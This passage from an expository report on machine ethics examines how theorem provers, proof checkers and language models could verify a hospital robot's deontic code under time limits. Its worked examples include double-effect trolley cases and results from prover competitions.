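3. Otherwise it applies DCEC's modal rules to the original formulas, adds the conclusions, and returns to step 1.

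Suppose that R2 knows a pump is leaking and that every leaking pump is unsafe. The goal is to prove that this pump is unsafe. In the first round, SNARK receives the general statement about pumps, but the statement about R2's knowledge is replaced by a single letter, k, so the goal does not follow. The rule that whatever an agent knows is true then adds Leaking(pump), and SNARK finds the proof in the second round. SNARK can't replace names inside the knowledge operator K, because it receives only k.

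Replacing the duty in a norm such as ∀x(InPain(x) → O Relieved(x)) with a letter would also hide the variable x. A prover has to substitute a particular patient's name for x first, or the conclusion would not specify whom to relieve.

Step 2 can run forever, because first-order validity is only semidecidable. A program that waits for SNARK to finish may never apply the modal rule it needs. Each call therefore needs a time limit, and the program must return to unfinished calls with longer limits so that it doesn't permanently miss a proof. The robot's deadline eventually cuts off this process.

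### Two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the system on the doctrine of double effect, a principle about actions with both good and bad effects. In their formal version, such an action is allowed if

1. it is not forbidden,
2. the good outweighs the bad by more than a set amount,
3. the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one, and
4. no bad effect is a means to a good one.

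They also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform the action, but leave it out of the formal version because it requires reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a four-layer robot architecture whose last layer adds a logic for such reasoning.

In both test cases, a runaway trolley is heading towards two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills that person. Each death has a value of −1, so either action improves the outcome by 1 if each death counts once. The threshold is 0.5.

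The cases differ in the fourth condition. To test whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes all formulas that mention the things involved in the first effect and checks whether the second still occurs. Without the person on the side track, the switch still saves the two, so the death is a side effect. Without the person whom the agent pushes, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect". It gives odd results when the two effects involve the same object. For example, if someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks, deleting the formulas that mention the window leaves nothing to break.

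| | Switching the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Testing whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | allowed | not allowed |

The checks for the first and third conditions took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The total is about 4.2 seconds, or 2.1 seconds per case. A car at 50 km/h travels about 29 metres in that time. Newer computers would be faster, but a robot with a tenth of a second to decide would need a speed-up of about twenty times, even for a theory of fewer than 40 formulas.

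These cases come from a psychological study that used 19 trolley problems. The formalization gives the expected verdict on the standard pair of cases. This result doesn't show how the running time grows with the number of people, actions or norms, because the two theories are nearly the same size and share most of their content. The designers also supplied the premise that the agent ought to save both people, whereas a robot on a ward would have to derive that premise from its code.

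To check the conditions about prohibition and bad intentions, the program must show that something is *not* provable, which no procedure can always do in an undecidable logic. A robot applying the doctrine under a time limit would therefore act whenever it missed a prohibition and the other conditions seemed to hold.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to use the doctrine to check systems not based on logic, such as planners. Such a system would have to reveal its intentions and the prohibitions it recognises, so they consider a black box impossible to verify. They expect efficiency problems because first-order logic is undecidable, and propose reducing these problems with a library of common proof patterns. They are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software routinely overcome the same difficulty.

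### Encoding a logic in a more expressive one

The 2006 paper describes a plan to translate modal codes into first-order logic. In the encoding that Bringsjord and colleagues sketch, the deontic operators and the connectives "and", "or" and "not" become functions. Each formula then names an individual, and a predicate T marks the theorems. R1's duty to keep life support on becomes T(o(r1, n(term))), where o stands for "ought to see to it that" and n for "not". The logic's rules become axioms, such as "if T(imp(x, y)) and T(x), then T(y)", where imp stands for "if … then".

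Any first-order prover can process these formulas, but it can't use its built-in methods for "and" and "or" on the encoded connectives, so it has to derive even simple propositional steps from the axioms about T. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that implementing an entire proof theory in first-order logic is accurate but can be "excruciatingly slow", which is why they built ShadowProver.

This encoding also loses the guarantee of termination. On the night ward, permission to switch on the corridor lamp does not follow from the code. A decision procedure for SDL halts with that result, but a first-order prover working from the axioms about T can keep deriving ever longer theorems without halting, none of them about permission to switch on the lamp.

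LogiKEy, a framework for designing ethical reasoners, encodes what formulas mean instead of how to prove them. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, use higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. A deontic formula becomes a property of possible worlds. For example, m becomes the property of being a world where the patient gets her medication. If R(w, v) means that v is an ideal alternative to w, the definition of permission is

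P = λφ. λw. ∃v(R(w, v) ∧ φ(v)).

P takes a formula φ and a world w, written λφ. λw., and yields "true" if φ holds at some ideal alternative to w. If designers add the condition that every world has an ideal alternative, they get SDL, and a prover can derive axiom D. Quantifiers over individuals and over states of affairs work the same way, so a designer can write all three quantifiers of the First Law.

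HOL has complete proof systems only under Leon Henkin's semantics, in which "all properties" may cover fewer than all sets of individuals. This agrees with the earlier result that quantifying over all sets of worlds makes a deontic logic with individuals non-semidecidable. Anything HOL provers establish under Henkin's semantics also holds under the full semantics, where "all properties" covers every set of individuals, but they cannot prove some formulas that are valid only under the full semantics.

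With the encoding in place, designers can use existing tools such as Isabelle/HOL, an interactive proof assistant. Its component Sledgehammer sends problems to several automated provers, and the model finders Nitpick and Nunchaku search for counterexamples. Designers can also change the underlying logic and see what the same norms imply. Researchers have encoded SDL, Åqvist's system E, a conditional deontic logic by Carmo and Jones, and two input/output operations in this way. The case studies include data protection law and a moral theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, these studies give evidence that HOL's undecidability "often does not hinder efficient experimentation".

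That evidence concerns designers, who can wait or suggest an intermediate step. The same paper describes a possible ethical reasoner that would assess a robot's proposed actions before the robot carries them out, and a missing answer would have more serious consequences there.

Benzmüller and colleagues reply to worries about undecidability that a decidable question translates into a decidable part of HOL. For example, if O(p ∧ q) has to hold at every world, it becomes

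∀w∀v(¬R(w, v) ∨ (p(v) ∧ q(v))).

This belongs to the guarded fragment of first-order logic, where each group of quantified variables occurs together in a simple formula such as R(w, v). This fragment is decidable, but a program halts on all formulas in it only if the program uses a method guaranteed to halt on them.

Some decidable logics also translate into formulas outside this fragment. The axiom Op → OOp requires the ideal alternatives of ideal alternatives to be ideal alternatives as well:

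∀u∀v∀w((R(u, v) ∧ R(v, w)) → R(u, w)).

No simple formula here contains all three variables. Suppose a code consists of Om, and the question is whether Ol follows, where l means "the lamp is on". A general-purpose prover can introduce an ideal alternative, then an ideal alternative to that one, and so on. The patient gets her medication in each, no contradiction appears, and the prover may never stop. A model finder can end the search with two worlds, the actual one and an ideal alternative where the patient gets her medication and the lamp is off. Running a complete prover and an exhaustive model finder side by side decides SDL with this axiom, as it does Murakami's logic, but it may not finish before the robot's deadline.

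### Four million formulas and faster provers

The 2006 paper gave two reasons for hope about speed: a code and its surroundings would take no more than four million formulas, and competitions showed provers getting faster. The second claim has held up well. The competition it cited, CASC, is still held every year, using problems from the Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers (TPTP) library. In TPTP's 2025 results, the prover Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of 500 first-order problems, while Prover9, an older program that the organisers enter unchanged for comparison, solved 119. Progress is uneven, since the previous version of Vampire solved 466 of the same problems. Vampire won every division again in July 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026).

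The results vary with the kind of problem. The table also includes a result from *UF (Single Query Track)* (2025), part of SMT-COMP. SMT-COMP is a competition for solvers that combine propositional reasoning with other theories, and its UF category consists of first-order problems with quantifiers and function symbols.

| Problems in 2025 | Prover | Solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
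| First-order theorems | Vampire 5.0 | 455 of 500 (91%) | 6.6 s |
| Higher-order theorems | Vampire 5.0 | 449 of 500 (90%) | 6.4 s |
| Theorems from Sledgehammer | Vampire 5.0 | 434 of 1,000 (43%) | 1.9 s |
| First-order non-theorems, with sorts | Vampire 5.0 | 110 of 150 (73%) | 1.3 s |
| Effectively propositional problems | Vampire 5.0 | 186 of 200 (93%) | 9.3 s |
| First-order problems at SMT-COMP | cvc5 | 1,158 of 2,857 (41%) | about 200 s |

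Effectively propositional problems are first-order problems that a program can decide by listing finitely many instances. Although these problems are decidable, Vampire failed to solve 14 of them within the time limit.

The time limits in prover competitions are long compared with the time a robot may have. SMT-COMP allowed 20 minutes per problem, and cvc5 reached that limit on 1,699 problems. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) gives a minimum limit of two minutes per problem for the July 2026 competition, and a log from TPTP (2026) shows a first-order run with a three-minute limit. A robot with a tenth of a second would have 1/1,800 of those three minutes. Sutcliffe notes that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly, so the number of problems solved would fall by less than a factor of 1,800. But Vampire's average of 6.6 seconds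 on first-order theorems depended on parallel search, and the corresponding processor time was 41 seconds.

These percentages do not predict how many of a ward's questions a prover would answer. CASC rates problems from 0 (easy) to 1 (unsolved) and in 2026 chose from those rated 0.21 to 0.99, which excludes problems that most provers solve and problems that none has solved. Many everyday questions on a ward are probably easier than the competition problems. But every problem in the theorem divisions has a proof, whereas the permission a robot seeks may not be provable.

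CASC also covers only classical logic, so it can test provers on a code written in modal logic only after someone has translated it, and it doesn't measure how much the translation slows proof search. The QMLTP library has about 600 problems for provers of first-order modal logic, but most have nothing to do with norms. As Stenseke and Balkenius remarked, machine ethics lacks benchmarks of its own.

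The first claim's figure of four million formulas is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to find. If most of the formulas describe a floor plan, a prover that ignores them can quickly answer a question about a dose. But a handful of formulas can describe the run of any Turing machine, so a small set can also be hard. The trolley cases took about two seconds each with roughly 40 formulas.

### Proofs that come from outside

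The earlier proof that a record is obligatory on the night ward has five lines, one of which is an instance of axiom K. A program that searches for this proof from the axioms has to pick the right instance of K from infinitely many. A program that checks the proof only has to compare each of the five lines with the axioms, the code and the lines before it.

Checking a proof is easy relative to its length, but the proof may be very long. In an undecidable logic, no computable limit on proof length is sufficient for every provable formula, for the same reason that no computable time limit is long enough for every search.

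The steps also have to be small. A line such as "this follows from the previous forty by first-order logic" forces the checker to search for the missing proof. CASC's rules for 2026 therefore ask for reasonably fine-grained steps, and the organisers now record how many earlier formulas a single step combines. ProoVer (2026), the first competition for proof checkers, gives them both valid proofs and "evil" ones with deliberate errors. It uses first-order problems, and each proof derives a contradiction from the axioms and the negated conclusion, according to ProoVer's *Proof Structure*. ProoVer allows checkers to call an external prover for some steps, so checking can still involve some search.

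Suppose a hospital's server searches for proofs and sends them to R2, which has only a checker. R2 can use the results of long searches on powerful machines, and an error in the server's prover cannot make R2 accept an invalid proof. The checker is a much smaller program than a prover like Vampire, which makes it easier to verify. But a prover may not supply an acceptable proof with every answer. In the 2025 first-order division, iProver solved 367 problems but gave an acceptable proof for only 278. R2 would have to disregard the other 89 answers.

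R2 must also check that the proof uses only premises from its code and from facts it has established. Otherwise, the proof might assume that the patient has consented when R2 has not established this. Facts can also change while the server is working. A proof that a dose is permissible because H2 has had none for four hours becomes useless if a nurse gives her one in the meantime. A two-part proof like the one described earlier is safer, because R2 itself checks the conditions just before it acts.

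If the server finds no proof in time, R2 is in the same position as before, since the limits on built-in provers apply to R2 and the server together. If the server finds a finite countermodel, it can send it to R2 to show that no prohibition follows from the code, and R2 can verify it by model checking.

### Language models as provers and translators

With a reliable checker, proofs can come from a language model, a program that learns to produce text from many examples. Language models often produce plausible but invalid arguments, which the checker rejects. In *Nature* in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described AlphaProof, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning and writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate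 the problems into Lean first, and the search took days.

Better search of this kind can help a robot find more proofs before its deadline, but the logic remains undecidable. A language model with a sound checker and a time limit still misses infinitely many theorems, and further training only changes which ones it misses.

Language models can also translate English into formulas. AlphaProof's developers used one to turn informal mathematics into practice problems. Mistranslations do little harm there, because the wrong problem is still useful practice, but in an ethical code they change what the robot may do. A language model might, for example, translate "a nurse ought to stay on the ward" as ∃x O Stay(x) when the hospital meant O∃x Stay(x). A proof checker can't detect this mistake, because both formulas are well formed and it checks only whether the proofs from them are valid.

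Human experts make such mistakes too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first condition for double effect is that the action is not forbidden. In their notation, the printed formula requires that the following is not provable:

¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).

Here σ describes the situation and α is the type of action. On the usual reading, "it ought to be that the action does not happen" means that the action is forbidden, so the formula with ¬ in front means that it is not forbidden, that is, permitted. The printed condition therefore holds when the program *cannot* prove that the action is permitted. The first ¬ is probably a slip, but it makes no difference if the background formulas prove neither that the action is forbidden nor that it is permitted. On a ward whose code lists permissions explicitly, however, the condition would reject the listed actions and allow forbidden ones,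 even if every proof were correct.

Designers can look for such errors with the tools they use for proofs. A model finder can produce situations that a formula allows, for the overseers to judge. A prover can compare translations by two people or two language models, and a person must decide any case where the translations disagree. Even if the translations agree, they may share a misreading.

A mistranslation that makes the code contradictory is especially dangerous, because in classical logic every action then has a valid proof that it is permissible. A faster prover would find these proofs sooner, and the checker would accept them. Designers can use a model finder before putting a code into service to look for a situation in which all the code's formulas are true. The code is consistent if the program finds one, but if it finds none before the time limit, the code may be contradictory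 or its models may be too large for the program to reach.
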